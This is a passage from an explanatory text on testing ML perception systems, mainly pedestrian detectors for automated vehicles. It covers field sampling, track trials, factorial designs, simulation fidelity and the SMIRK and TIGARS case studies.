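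Testers can also lose difficult cases after collecting them. For example, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, examines photographs of the back of the eye, and some photographs are too poor to use. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, one program could analyse only 66.7% of 1,716 patients, while another gave a result for 94.3%. An accuracy figure for the first program describes only two thirds of the people who came to be screened. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, calculated its accuracy figures without the photographs that human graders judged unusable.

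Accepting every image does not solve the problem either. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the program accepted more than 99% of eyes, but human graders judged 7.3% of the same eyes ungradable. A tester should therefore report how many inputs were unusable and what the system did with them. A pedestrian is in just as much danger when the lens is wet, so the operator should count an encounter with an unusable image as a miss unless the shuttle detects the problem and slows or stops.

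### A field evaluation in Indian eye clinics

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated a retinal-screening system after it had examined about 600,000 patients. About once a quarter, they drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the system, which comes close to sampling from the operational profile. The published results cover 4,537 patients screened at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. The sample has only one image per patient, which avoids the strongest form of clustering. Three ophthalmologists graded each image and settled their disagreements to produce the reference grade.

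The ophthalmologists found severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced grades, in 146 patients. The system graded four of them as moderate. Because it also refers moderate cases to a specialist, all 146 patients received a referral, and the paper reports a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. Among gradable images, the system's sensitivity (recall) for the advanced grades was 97.0%, with a 95% interval of 92.6% to 99.2%.

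Zero unreferred patients out of 146 is good evidence, but it cannot establish a miss rate of zero. The formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of about 2.0%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 patients with advanced disease since 2019. If the true miss rate were 2%, around 450 others would have gone home without a referral.

The result also depends on what counts as a miss. Of the 398 patients in a broader category that includes diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), 3.7% received no referral.

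The system classified 20.9% of images as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. It also referred those patients, which protected them but added to the specialists' workload. Ungradable images were about twice as common among patients over 60.

The reference grades have two weaknesses. The study kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The graders also worked from the same kind of photograph as the system, covering a 45° field, so both could have missed disease near the edge of the retina. Several of the study's authors worked for Google or Verily, the companies behind the system, so an independent replication would strengthen the result.

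### When the street or the software changes

An open log covers only the period in which the tester collected it. The shuttle's route may later gain a school, lose its street lamps or fill with electric scooters. Brant and colleagues recommend continued monitoring because camera settings and patient populations drift. Their quarterly sampling is a practical model for the shuttle operator, who could score a fresh random sample of trips each quarter and check whether the miss rate has risen. However, a small sample would reveal only a large change and would contain very few unlit night trips.

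Each new version of the software needs its own miss rate, and software usually changes faster than streets do. *Certified Control* (2021) likewise argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles already driven. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that results from an earlier version of a neural network can support confidence in a later one, because engineers cannot explain in enough detail how either version works.

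Engineers can measure a new version's accuracy cheaply by replaying stored recordings. In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026), Britain's measurement institute, similarly tested a police facial recognition program, Corsight Apollo 4, on data that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to evaluate a different company's software. Reusing recordings allows a direct comparison between versions, but it cannot show how well the new software works with cameras or street conditions that have changed since the recording.

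Stored recordings also become less useful for testing each time developers learn from them. If the operator keeps adjusting the detector until it finds the five missed pedestrians, a perfect score on the same 2,000 encounters will be weak evidence of how well it will detect pedestrians next winter. The operator needs some recordings that the developers have never seen, and has to replace them once the developers have used the results to make changes.

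## What accuracy in controlled real trials supports

Open testing is slow to collect encounters on unlit nights. On a closed road with the street lamps off, the shuttle operator could stage 200 of them in a few nights, using a dummy on a motorised platform. The shuttle's camera would still record real light reflected from a real coat, so the result would not depend on a model of the camera or of darkness. Staging also protects the public. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that tests on open roads put other road users at risk from the failures testers are trying to find.

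Fog and rain chambers do the same for weather. Outdoors, the operator might wait weeks for fog, and its thickness would differ each time. A chamber can hold the fog steady while the tester repeats a crossing, but its length limits the detection distances it can test. A 30 m chamber would be long enough for the shuttle's 15 m deadline, but not for the stop-sign detector described earlier, which has to work at 80 m.

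### Instruments and repetition

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) shows how closely testers can control a physical scene. AAA, the American motoring association, tested systems that brake automatically for pedestrians. Its drivers approached at 40 km/h while a low robotic platform carried an adult dummy across the road at walking pace. Satellite positioning located the platform to within 2 cm, and instruments recorded its distance from the car 100 times a second. A sensor on the brake pedal confirmed that the driver had not braked. AAA repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy strayed more than 10 cm from its path.

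Even in controlled tests, repeated runs can end differently. In five night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, a 2025 Chevrolet Malibu stopped in time once, hit the dummy at reduced speed three times, and failed to respond once. A tester who made only one run could have reported any of these outcomes.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested an automated car on a Californian track with a dummy that hesitated partway across the road. They describe track testing as expensive, laborious and slow to set up, which helps explain why published trials often have only a few runs per condition.

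### Testing two factors together

Suppose the shuttle operator suspects that both darkness and dark clothing cause misses. A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors. The operator stages 200 crossings in each of four night conditions, with these invented results:

| | Light clothing | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lit street | 0 misses in 200 (0%) | 2 misses in 200 (1%) |
| Unlit street | 0 misses in 200 (0%) | 24 misses in 200 (12%) |

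Switching off the lamps makes no measured difference for people in light clothing, but it adds 11 percentage points to the miss rate for people in dark clothing. Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The size of this interaction is

(12% − 1%) − (0% − 0%) = 11 percentage points.

An operator who changed one factor at a time would have overlooked this interaction. Starting with light clothing on a lit street, they would have seen no misses with the lamps off, and a 1% miss rate with the lamps back on and a dark coat. Adding the two effects would have predicted a 1% miss rate for dark clothing on an unlit street, but the rate in the full trial was 12%.

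The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the lamps did not matter for dark clothing, each of the 26 misses would have been equally likely to happen on the lit or the unlit street, and the probability of 24 or more happening on the unlit street would be less than one in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the operator had staged every unlit, dark-clothed crossing on one evening, condensation on the lens could account for all 24 misses. Running all four combinations every night, in random order, is safer because the weather and the state of the lens then affect them about equally.

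Pooling the four conditions gives 26 misses in 800 runs, or 3.25%. That rate doesn't apply to any real population of pedestrians, because the operator decided that a quarter of the runs would have a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit street. The operator should therefore report the four rates separately.

The results also don't show that the detector meets the operator's 1% limit. By the rule for a clean record, 200 runs without a miss give an upper bound of 1.5%, so even the two conditions with no misses would have needed 299 runs each. The problem is more serious on unlit streets, where a 12% miss rate for dark clothing would push the overall rate above 1% if more than one pedestrian in twelve wore dark clothes, even if the detector never missed anyone in light clothing.

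A full factorial trial soon becomes too large as factors are added. The stop-sign detector's list of conditions had 1,728 combinations. At 299 runs each, a full trial would take 516,672 runs, or nearly five years of continuous testing at five minutes a run. Testers can instead test only a few factors they have reason to suspect, or run a selection of combinations in which every pair of levels from different factors appears at least once. Such a selection would include the shuttle's combination of an unlit street and dark clothing, but it could miss a failure that also required rain.

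### From a failing combination to a cause

The factorial trial shows where the detector fails, and the recordings can help to show why. Since the operator knows where the dummy stood in every image, engineers can examine each of the 24 misses:

- If the coat and the hedge behind it have almost the same brightness, the camera has not captured enough information, and the shuttle may need better headlights or a thermal camera.
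- If the dummy is visible but its box scored just below the confidence threshold, retraining might help. So might a lower threshold, at the cost of more false alarms.
- If the detector found the dummy in most images but the tracking software reported it too late, retraining the network is unlikely to be the best remedy.

The operator can then test this explanation by repeating the unlit, dark-clothed crossing in front of a pale wall. If low contrast with the hedge caused the misses, most of them should disappear. If they don't, the engineers have to look for another cause.

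Tests of production cars give less insight, because outside testers usually see the vehicle's behavior but not its detector's output. AAA could narrow down the cause somewhat by recording warnings as well as braking. By day, a 2024 Honda Accord warned its driver when the dummy was 17–18 m away. At night, with the dummy in the same ordinary clothing, it warned in only three of five runs, at 7–11 m. The brakes and road surface were the same, so the likely cause is that the car's sensing worked less well in the dark. A 2025 Toyota Camry warned at 20–24 m both by day and at night.

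AAA's tests of a 2025 Tesla Model 3 show how far a vehicle's response can differ from its perception. In five daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the car always gave a warning, at 24–27 m, but never braked automatically. It avoided the dummy in three runs only because the driver released the accelerator and the motor slowed the car. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. A tester would therefore record zero failures or five, depending on whether the test counted missing warnings or missing automatic braking. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, the car braked in all five runs. Its software may require a more confident detection for braking than for a warning, but AAA's measurements are not enough to determine whether it does.

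### Reflective clothing and street lighting

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) reports a factorial trial of clothing and lighting by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The institute drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards a crossing dummy dressed in black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing; federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams in all 12 combinations of clothing and lighting, and high beams in one further test with black clothing and no road lighting.

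The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. These are the results for the Honda and the Mazda on low beams:

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
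| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Compared with plain black clothing, the reflective jacket increased the CX-5's average speed reduction from 30% to 53% on the unlit road but lowered it from 84% to 62% at 20 lux. A general claim about reflective jackets based on a trial at only one of these lighting levels would have been wrong at the other.

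Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips at any lighting level, although such strips help human drivers to recognise a moving person. The cause is unknown. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the detection algorithms not robust enough to handle changes in how pedestrians look at night. The trial measured the response of the whole vehicle, so its results cannot be used to distinguish these explanations from a fault in the braking logic. The Forester stopped in time in all but one run, so a production car could handle these scenes.

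The trial was small. One collision made up 2% of the Forester's runs, which implies roughly 50 runs over 13 combinations, or about four each. The CR-V's apparent decline from 95% to 62% for white clothing as light increased could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The complete lack of response to the strips is harder to explain by such variation, because it recurred in two cars at three lighting levels.

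AAA's trial also varied clothing and time of day, with at least five runs in every combination. At night, its four cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothing and in 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothing. The totals differ by only one run, but the results for individual cars changed in opposite directions. With high-visibility clothing, the Malibu went from one successful run to three, while the Accord went from two to none and gave no warning in any run.

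Five night runs with each type of clothing are too few to establish whether clothing affected the Accord. It gave three warnings in the ten runs, all with ordinary clothing. If clothing made no difference, all three would still fall in the ordinary-clothing runs one time in twelve. The evidence for a difference between day and night is much stronger. With high-visibility clothing, the Accord avoided the dummy in all five daytime runs and in none of the five night runs, a split that would occur only one time in 252 if lighting made no difference. In the IIHS test at 20 lux, the Honda CR-V slowed by 39% for black clothing and not at all for a reflective jacket, which adds some support for a clothing effect in Honda's systems.

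### Published tests and crash records

Before the clothing trial, the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night test, in which the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Manufacturers know such protocols in advance and can tune their systems to them. The later failures could reflect such tuning by Honda or a system that was sensitive to small changes. Either way, the rating is evidence of performance under the published conditions and little beyond them. An operator can get better evidence by withholding some combinations of clothing, location and timing from the developers until the final test.

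Crash records provide a check independent of any test protocol. IIHS reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads. Kidd and Spivey cite Cicchino's 2022 study of police-reported crashes for the difference between day and night. The difference matters because about 77% of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to figures AAA cites.

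These records come from real streets and pedestrians, but they measure the combined performance of the vehicle and its driver. An attentive driver may brake before the system needs to, and a late detection may reduce a fatal impact to a minor one. The records also cover older cars. In AAA's 2019 tests, four models did not respond in any of 16 night runs, whereas their 2024 and 2025 successors avoided the dummy in 12 of 20.

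The weak results in the dark influenced regulation. The institute's president said the institute had specifically asked NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to require systems that detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight (Carrier Management, 2024). In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph, and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

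The track tests in the US standard for automatic emergency braking put cars through several scenarios at increasing speeds, and the car has to avoid a collision. The tests measure the performance of the whole vehicle, so a car with an excellent detector could still fail because it brakes too late. Such tests are also difficult to write. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) reports that NHTSA had to correct an error in the scenario where an obstruction hides the pedestrian.

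Most manufacturers currently have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking standard. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline to September 2031, although it titled the announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, as if the extension were settled. NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. An industry lawsuit against the standard was on hold as of April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

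### Dummies, backgrounds and timing

The conditions that make a track trial repeatable also limit what its accuracy figure covers. AAA's dummy represents a man of average build, about 1.8 m tall, and the platform adds 8 cm. The dummy doesn't stoop, push a pram or turn back halfway across. A detector may recognise it more or less easily than a person, and could even learn to recognise the platform. The operator could compare detection of the dummy with detection of volunteers of different sizes, first with the shuttle parked and then with it passing at a safe distance.

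AAA ran every test on a dry, flat, straight stretch of asphalt at a Californian airfield. More runs there would reduce the uncertainty about that scene but add no information about other streets. Similarly, if the shuttle's operator stages all 200 unlit crossings in dark clothing in front of one hedge, the 12% miss rate is good evidence about performance at that spot. Twenty runs at each of ten places along the route would give better evidence about the route, for the same reason that the operator should spread open testing over many trips.

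Staged timing also restricts these trials. AAA's dummy always started 4 m from the centre of the car's path and crossed at 5 km/h, timed to meet the middle of the bumper. Based on AAA's published speeds and distances, the car was about 40 m away whenever the dummy began to move. Real pedestrians also stand still at the kerb, run, or step out when a car is much closer. The operator can vary the starting point, speed and delay, but only to include behaviour that somebody has thought of.

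A trial in which somebody crosses on every run also cannot measure false alarms. The operator needs empty runs with the shadows, posts and parked vehicles that might trigger a false report. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a news report for truck drivers, describes a federal investigation into 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked for obstacles that were not there. Truckers had separately told regulators that the shadow of an overpass had set off automatic braking, a fault that a test track without an overpass could not have reproduced.

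## What accuracy in simulation supports

A simulator can add an overpass that the test track lacked and position the sun so that the overpass casts a shadow across the road. It can also show a child running out from behind a van on an unlit street, which would be unsafe to stage with a real child. The resulting accuracy figure measures how well the perception component handles computer-generated sensor data. How far it supports a claim about real streets depends on how the tester produced the data and what the tester wants to conclude.

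### From scene description to score

The tester starts with a scene description, a file that lists the lights, the weather, and every object with its position, shape, material and movement. For the shuttle, the file might specify that the street lamps are off and that a woman in a dark coat stands at the kerb and steps out when the shuttle is 30 m away. The simulated street contains only what somebody has put in the file.

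A renderer then computes the light that would reach the camera. Conventional renderers work from shapes, materials and light sources. Others, such as the neural renderers described earlier, reconstruct a real street from recordings. A related technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a cloud of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. Reconstruction captures details that nobody would think to model, but it also captures the light at the time of recording, so it is hard to turn a sunny afternoon into an unlit night.

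A sensor model converts this light into the data a real sensor would deliver. For a camera, it has to reproduce the lens's distortion and glare, the blur that a long exposure adds to moving objects, and the noise, which matters most in the dark. If light releases N electrons in a pixel, the count varies randomly by about √N, and the camera's electronics add a read noise r, so the total noise is about √(N + r²).

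Suppose that a hedge yields 30 electrons per pixel and a coat in front of it yields 20, with read noise of r = 5 electrons (invented numbers). The difference is 10 electrons, and the random variation in that difference is √(30 + 25 + 20 + 25), also 10. In light a hundred times stronger, the difference is 1,000 electrons and the variation only about 71. A simulator that darkens a daytime image without adding noise therefore makes the coat much easier to see than it would be at night.

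For lidar, the simulator follows each laser pulse to the first surface it meets and computes the distance and the strength of the returning light. That strength falls with the square of the distance and depends on how much light the surface reflects. A real lidar may therefore get no usable return from a distant dark coat, while a simplified model that reports a point for every surface within range would always report points on it.

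The component processes the simulated data as it would real data, and a program scores its output against the simulator's record of the scene. The tester still has to set the scoring rules, such as whether a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van counts as a miss.

### Why testers use simulation

Besides keeping people out of danger, simulation allows far more runs than a track. If a simulated run took 30 seconds, a hundred computers could finish the full factorial trial of the stop-sign detector in under two days, instead of nearly five years on a track. But the scenes have to differ, because a trained network is deterministic and a thousand identical runs would provide no more information than one.

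Exact repetition helps testers find the cause of a miss. They can rerun the same encounter with a paler coat, a different hedge or one more street lamp. They can also remove the camera noise and leave everything else unchanged, which is impossible on a track.

### What each use of simulation requires

Finding failures requires less accuracy from a simulator than its other uses do. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a simulated child standing beside an advertising pillar. The detector might not miss a real child there, because an unrealistic reflection on the simulated pillar might have caused the error. The operator can check by placing a child-sized dummy beside a real pillar. If the detector misses the dummy too, the operator has found a real weakness, even if the simulator renders other streets badly. If it detects the dummy, the operator has lost an evening's work. Even a crude simulator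 can therefore be worth using if enough of the failures found with it turn out to be real.

A pass in simulation is harder to check than a failure, because the operator can't restage 10,000 scenes in which the detector succeeded. In any of them, a real pedestrian might have been harder to see than the simulated one. If the detector would have failed in the real scene, the pass creates false confidence. To rely on a pass, the operator needs evidence that the simulator reproduces whatever makes pedestrians hard to detect in the condition being tested.

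Comparing two versions of the detector requires less accuracy from the simulator than measuring either one, provided that the simulator's errors affect both in much the same way. Suppose the old version misses 300 of 10,000 simulated pedestrians and the new one misses 200. If the simulated streets are too bright, both counts are probably too low, but the new version may still be better on real streets. Both versions process the same scenes, so the operator can focus on those where their results differ. If only the old version missed 140 of the pedestrians and only the new one missed 40, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The ranking could still be wrong for real streets if the new version relies on something peculiar to the simulator, such as unnaturally sharp outlines around people. This risk is greater if developers trained the new version on images from the same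 simulator.

Estimating a miss rate requires the most from the simulator, because the detector has to fail as often in simulation as it does in reality. Let m_s be its miss rate in the simulator, m_r its real miss rate and n the number of independent simulated encounters. If the operator uses the observed simulated rate as an estimate of m_r, the expected squared error is

(m_s − m_r)² + m_s(1 − m_s)/n

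The first term is modelling error and the second is sampling error. More runs reduce only the second.

More simulated runs can also make a wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians on real unlit streets, twice the operator's limit, but only 0.5% in simulation. The operator passes the detector if the 95% upper bound on its simulated miss rate is at most 1%. The detector has a 22% chance of passing with 299 runs, 44% with 1,000, 79% with 2,000 and almost 100% with 10,000. It would almost certainly fail a real trial of 2,000 independent encounters.

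### SMIRK: verification on synthetic images

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the perception component of SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road on a clear day, with the car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

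When the simulated radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK uses a neural network to check the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, then compresses and reconstructs the area of the image around the detection. It does this poorly for objects unlike those in its training data, so SMIRK does not brake when the reconstruction error is large.

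The team moved eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue through the same 616 scripted scenarios. These were 560 crossings, with different speeds, angles, distances and directions, and 56 walks along the road. Five geometric shapes served as objects the car should not brake for. The developers trained the networks on three of the figures and ran internal tests on two more. They reserved the last three, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, for the final verification. Engineers who had not worked on the network ran it on 208,884 images.

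| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements with the safety cage, but it fails the last requirement in the table as written. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences. The result was 2.3%, which passed only because the verification used a limit of 3%.

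The percentages in the first two rows are calculated over all images, including those without a pedestrian. The system with the cage detected the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that contain one within 80 m. This is still a per-image figure, and the images come from just 1,848 pedestrian scenarios. The verification has a sample of only three for judging how accuracy varies from person to person.

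The safety cage cut false positives within 80 m from 330 to 23 but raised misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. About 92% of the additional misses were images of the construction worker. Every figure went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about 29,000 of the images within 50 m. His miss rate there would be roughly 9%, which is above the 7% limit, although the pooled rate is well below it. A plausible cause is that the cage was trained on only three figures, all in casual or business clothes.

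SMIRK continues to ignore an object once the cage has rejected it, so even one of these misses could leave a person undetected for the rest of an encounter. The car braked in all four system tests that used the construction worker, so this did not happen in them.

Borg and colleagues tested the complete braking system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, including those four. The car braked at the first opportunity in every one and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m ahead, too close for the car to stop. In 13 further scenarios with geometric shapes, the car never braked.

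The false-positive results apply to nearly empty simulated scenes. Borg and colleagues warn that using a simulator to create the data limits the validity of the negative examples, the images of things other than pedestrians. Apart from drifting clouds, the background hardly varied. The developers had to add cylinders to the training data before the network could reliably distinguish people from simple shapes, and the verification then tested it on cubes and pyramids. A false-positive rate of 0.015% on the simulated road provides almost no evidence about how often SMIRK would brake for the signposts, scarecrows and calves on a real rural road.

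The radar had a similar weakness. In the simulator, all pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all shapes had the simplified signature of a sphere. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system results, and state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The study is strong evidence that a team can build a full safety case around a learned component, and it includes enough detail for outsiders to find problems like the construction worker's. But it did not compare the simulated images with real ones, so it cannot support a miss rate for real pedestrians.

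### TIGARS: a simulator that could not keep up

The main concern in SMIRK was whether the images were realistic. TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project, had trouble with the timing of incoming data. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project tested the software of an automated golf cart, which used a neural network to recognise people and vehicles and measured distance with a stereo camera and lidar.

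Their report compares four kinds of test. It treats all four as levels of simulation, although only the first two are simulated testing as defined here. This is a condensed version:

| Variant | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a virtual environment | Wide control, safe accident scenes, full monitoring, early and potentially cheap use, potentially strong repeatability | Unrealistic sensor data, heavy computing needs, results that may not carry over to reality |
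| Real hardware with virtual or artificial surroundings | Similar control, little or no accident risk, evidence about the hardware, involvement of users | Partly unrealistic input, constrained movement and timing, users who may behave differently |
| Real vehicle in a controlled trial | Real input, unanticipated events, low risk to the public | Less control, difficult repetition, faults that are harder to trace |
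| Real vehicle in public | Real input, unanticipated events | No control, greater risk to the public, difficult repetition, faults that are hard to trace |

The project's virtual tests did not achieve the strong repeatability that the table lists as a potential advantage. Even on a powerful computer, the software could process only about 57 seconds of sensor data per minute, and the delay accumulated. If the same happened in a simulation of the shuttle, the detector would be about three seconds behind after one minute. At 20 km/h the shuttle travels about 17 m in that time, which is more than the 15 m allowed for reporting a pedestrian. The scoring program might then record a miss caused only by the slow simulator.

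The lidar simulation was also too slow to run in full, so the team kept only the data from the front ±15 degrees, arguing that this did not affect their test cases. That is reasonable for obstacles straight ahead, but it limits what the results can support. At a distance of 15 m, the remaining field of view extends only 4 m to each side, so a pedestrian approaching from further out would not appear in the lidar data.

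The timing also varied between runs. The team tried to synchronise the lidar and object-detection data by time stamp, but the overall lag made this only a partial fix. The tests were therefore not repeatable. This undermines comparisons between software versions, because a changed result could come from the new software or from a different delay.

A separate TIGARS experiment shows why such comparisons need to go case by case. Researchers retrained a network that classified computer-network traffic as harmless or hostile. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of 170,603 test items that it had previously classified correctly. A new version of the shuttle's detector could likewise have a lower overall miss rate and still miss pedestrians the old version detected.

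The team also ran the real cart on rollers in a laboratory, with printed panels in place of people and cars. Like the room full of monitors described earlier, this was a simulated test of detecting cars. The network often classified one printed car as a bed, probably because of the white space around it on the panel. The error may have had more to do with the panel than with how the network would perform on a road, so engineers have to investigate a simulated miss before attributing it to the detector.

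Other laboratory failures were harder to dismiss. After a single brake signal, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. In one case, the lidar missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, which the lidar was supposed to cover. Neither problem had appeared in the virtual environment. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the virtual tests relied on assumptions about the purchased equipment that turned out to be wrong. They recommend that developers specify and justify the role of each kind of simulation and any changes they make to the system to accommodate it.

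### Current practice

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. Most described moving from testing models and software to testing hardware and complete vehicles, although they often returned to earlier stages when the software changed. They used simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for rare or hazardous situations, and physical tests where hardware behaviour, communication delays or sensor effects mattered.

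The practitioners judged a simulator by its purpose. One that is adequate for testing path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are expensive or difficult to reproduce. A path planner works from a pedestrian's position, whereas a detector has to find the pedestrian in the image. Some participants saw promise in 3D Gaussian splatting but said it still had difficulty with materials, reflections and objects that change shape.

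One participant pointed out that simulated and real performance can also differ because engineers often compress a network to fit the vehicle's computer. The compressed version may behave differently from the original. A simulated test of the original network would then cover a different version from the one used in the vehicle, however realistic the images.

Seven of the nine participants came through the researchers' existing contacts, and none worked in the United States, so the study cannot show how common these practices are. It does suggest that judging realism remains an unsolved problem. The participants had ways to collect more scenarios and improve their simulators, but Song and colleagues report no established method for deciding when the scenarios are realistic enough. The shuttle operator would need to run some of the same encounters in the simulator and on a real unlit street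 before using a simulated miss rate for unlit nights or pooling simulated encounters with real ones.

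## Measuring whether simulated accuracy predicts real accuracy

The shuttle operator has to run paired tests to find out whether a simulated miss rate predicts the real one. In each test, the tester stages an encounter with real sensors, recreates it in the simulator and compares the two results.

The two runs should differ only in the source of the sensor data. The operator therefore uses the same detector version, 15 m deadline and scoring program for both. They also build the simulated scene from measurements of the staged one, because a dummy rarely moves exactly as planned. If the shuttle brakes in only one run, the camera positions diverge and the later images show different views. To test the detector alone, the operator can drive the shuttle along a fixed path at a fixed speed up to the 15 m point and replay that path in the simulator.

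### Three kinds of agreement

A simulated test can match a real one in how the images (or lidar point clouds) look, in which objects the detector reports and where, or in the test's verdict. Image similarity is the easiest to measure because the tester doesn't have to run the detector. A common score is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical.

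A detector may respond differently to simulated and real images even when their similarity score is high. A pedestrian 20 m away fills well under 1% of a typical camera image. If the simulator draws the street perfectly but makes the pedestrian's coat slightly too bright, the score hardly changes, even though the detector depends on the coat. Synthetic and real inputs that look similar can also produce different internal representations and responses in a learned component, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their mapping study.

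In the model-car experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues compared real photographs with mixed-reality images, in which software had drawn only the obstacles. The mixed-reality images had an average SSIM of 0.93, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated images. Much of the similarity must have come from the background, which was real in both the photographs and the mixed-reality images. With a single obstacle, the boxes around the real and virtual versions had an IoU of between 0.68 and 0.90, depending on distance. With two obstacles placed to the sides at 1.6 m, the IoU was only 0.29. In that case, a detector that fitted its box perfectly to a virtual obstacle would have missed the real one's position by the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

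Similar detections can also lead to different verdicts. If the shuttle's detector first reports a pedestrian at 15.3 m in reality and at 14.7 m in simulation, the operator scores the real run as a pass and the simulated run as a miss. Conversely, different detections can lead to the same verdict, since the detector might fail to detect the pedestrian in different images in the two runs but meet the deadline in both. A claim about the miss rate therefore needs evidence that the verdicts agree, and those verdicts have to be about the detector rather than the whole vehicle.

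### A paired test of 300 encounters

Suppose the operator stages 300 demanding encounters, with dark clothing, rain, poor lighting and partly hidden dummies, and repeats each one in the simulator. These are the invented results:

| | Detected in reality | Missed in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected in simulation | 270 | 12 | 282 |
| Missed in simulation | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 276 | 24 | 300 |

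The simulated and real results match in 282 encounters (94%), mainly because the detector usually succeeds. A program that always reported a detection, without rendering anything, would match the real results in 276 encounters (92%).

Simulation reproduced only 12 of the 24 real misses. The other 12 are cases of false confidence, in which the component detected the pedestrian in simulation but not in reality. Another six misses occurred only in simulation. These are called false alarms, which here means simulated failures that do not occur in reality, not reports of pedestrians who aren't there.

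The rate of false confidence depends on whether the operator wants to know how well simulation reveals weaknesses or how far to trust a simulated pass. Simulation failed to reveal 12 of the 24 real misses (50%), while 12 of the 282 simulated passes were wrong (4.3%). Six of the 18 simulated misses (33%) would have sent engineers looking for a problem that did not occur on the street.

The correlation between the two sets of results uses all four cells of the table:

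r = (270 × 12 − 12 × 6) / √(282 × 18 × 276 × 24) ≈ 0.55

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two settings always agreed, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the simulated result gave no information about the real one. The correlation is undefined for the program that always reports a detection, because its results never vary. The correlation also determines how much simulated results can improve an estimate of the real miss rate.

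Comparing only the overall miss rates, 6% in simulation and 8% in reality, would have hidden most of these disagreements, because the six false alarms offset six of the 12 cases of false confidence.

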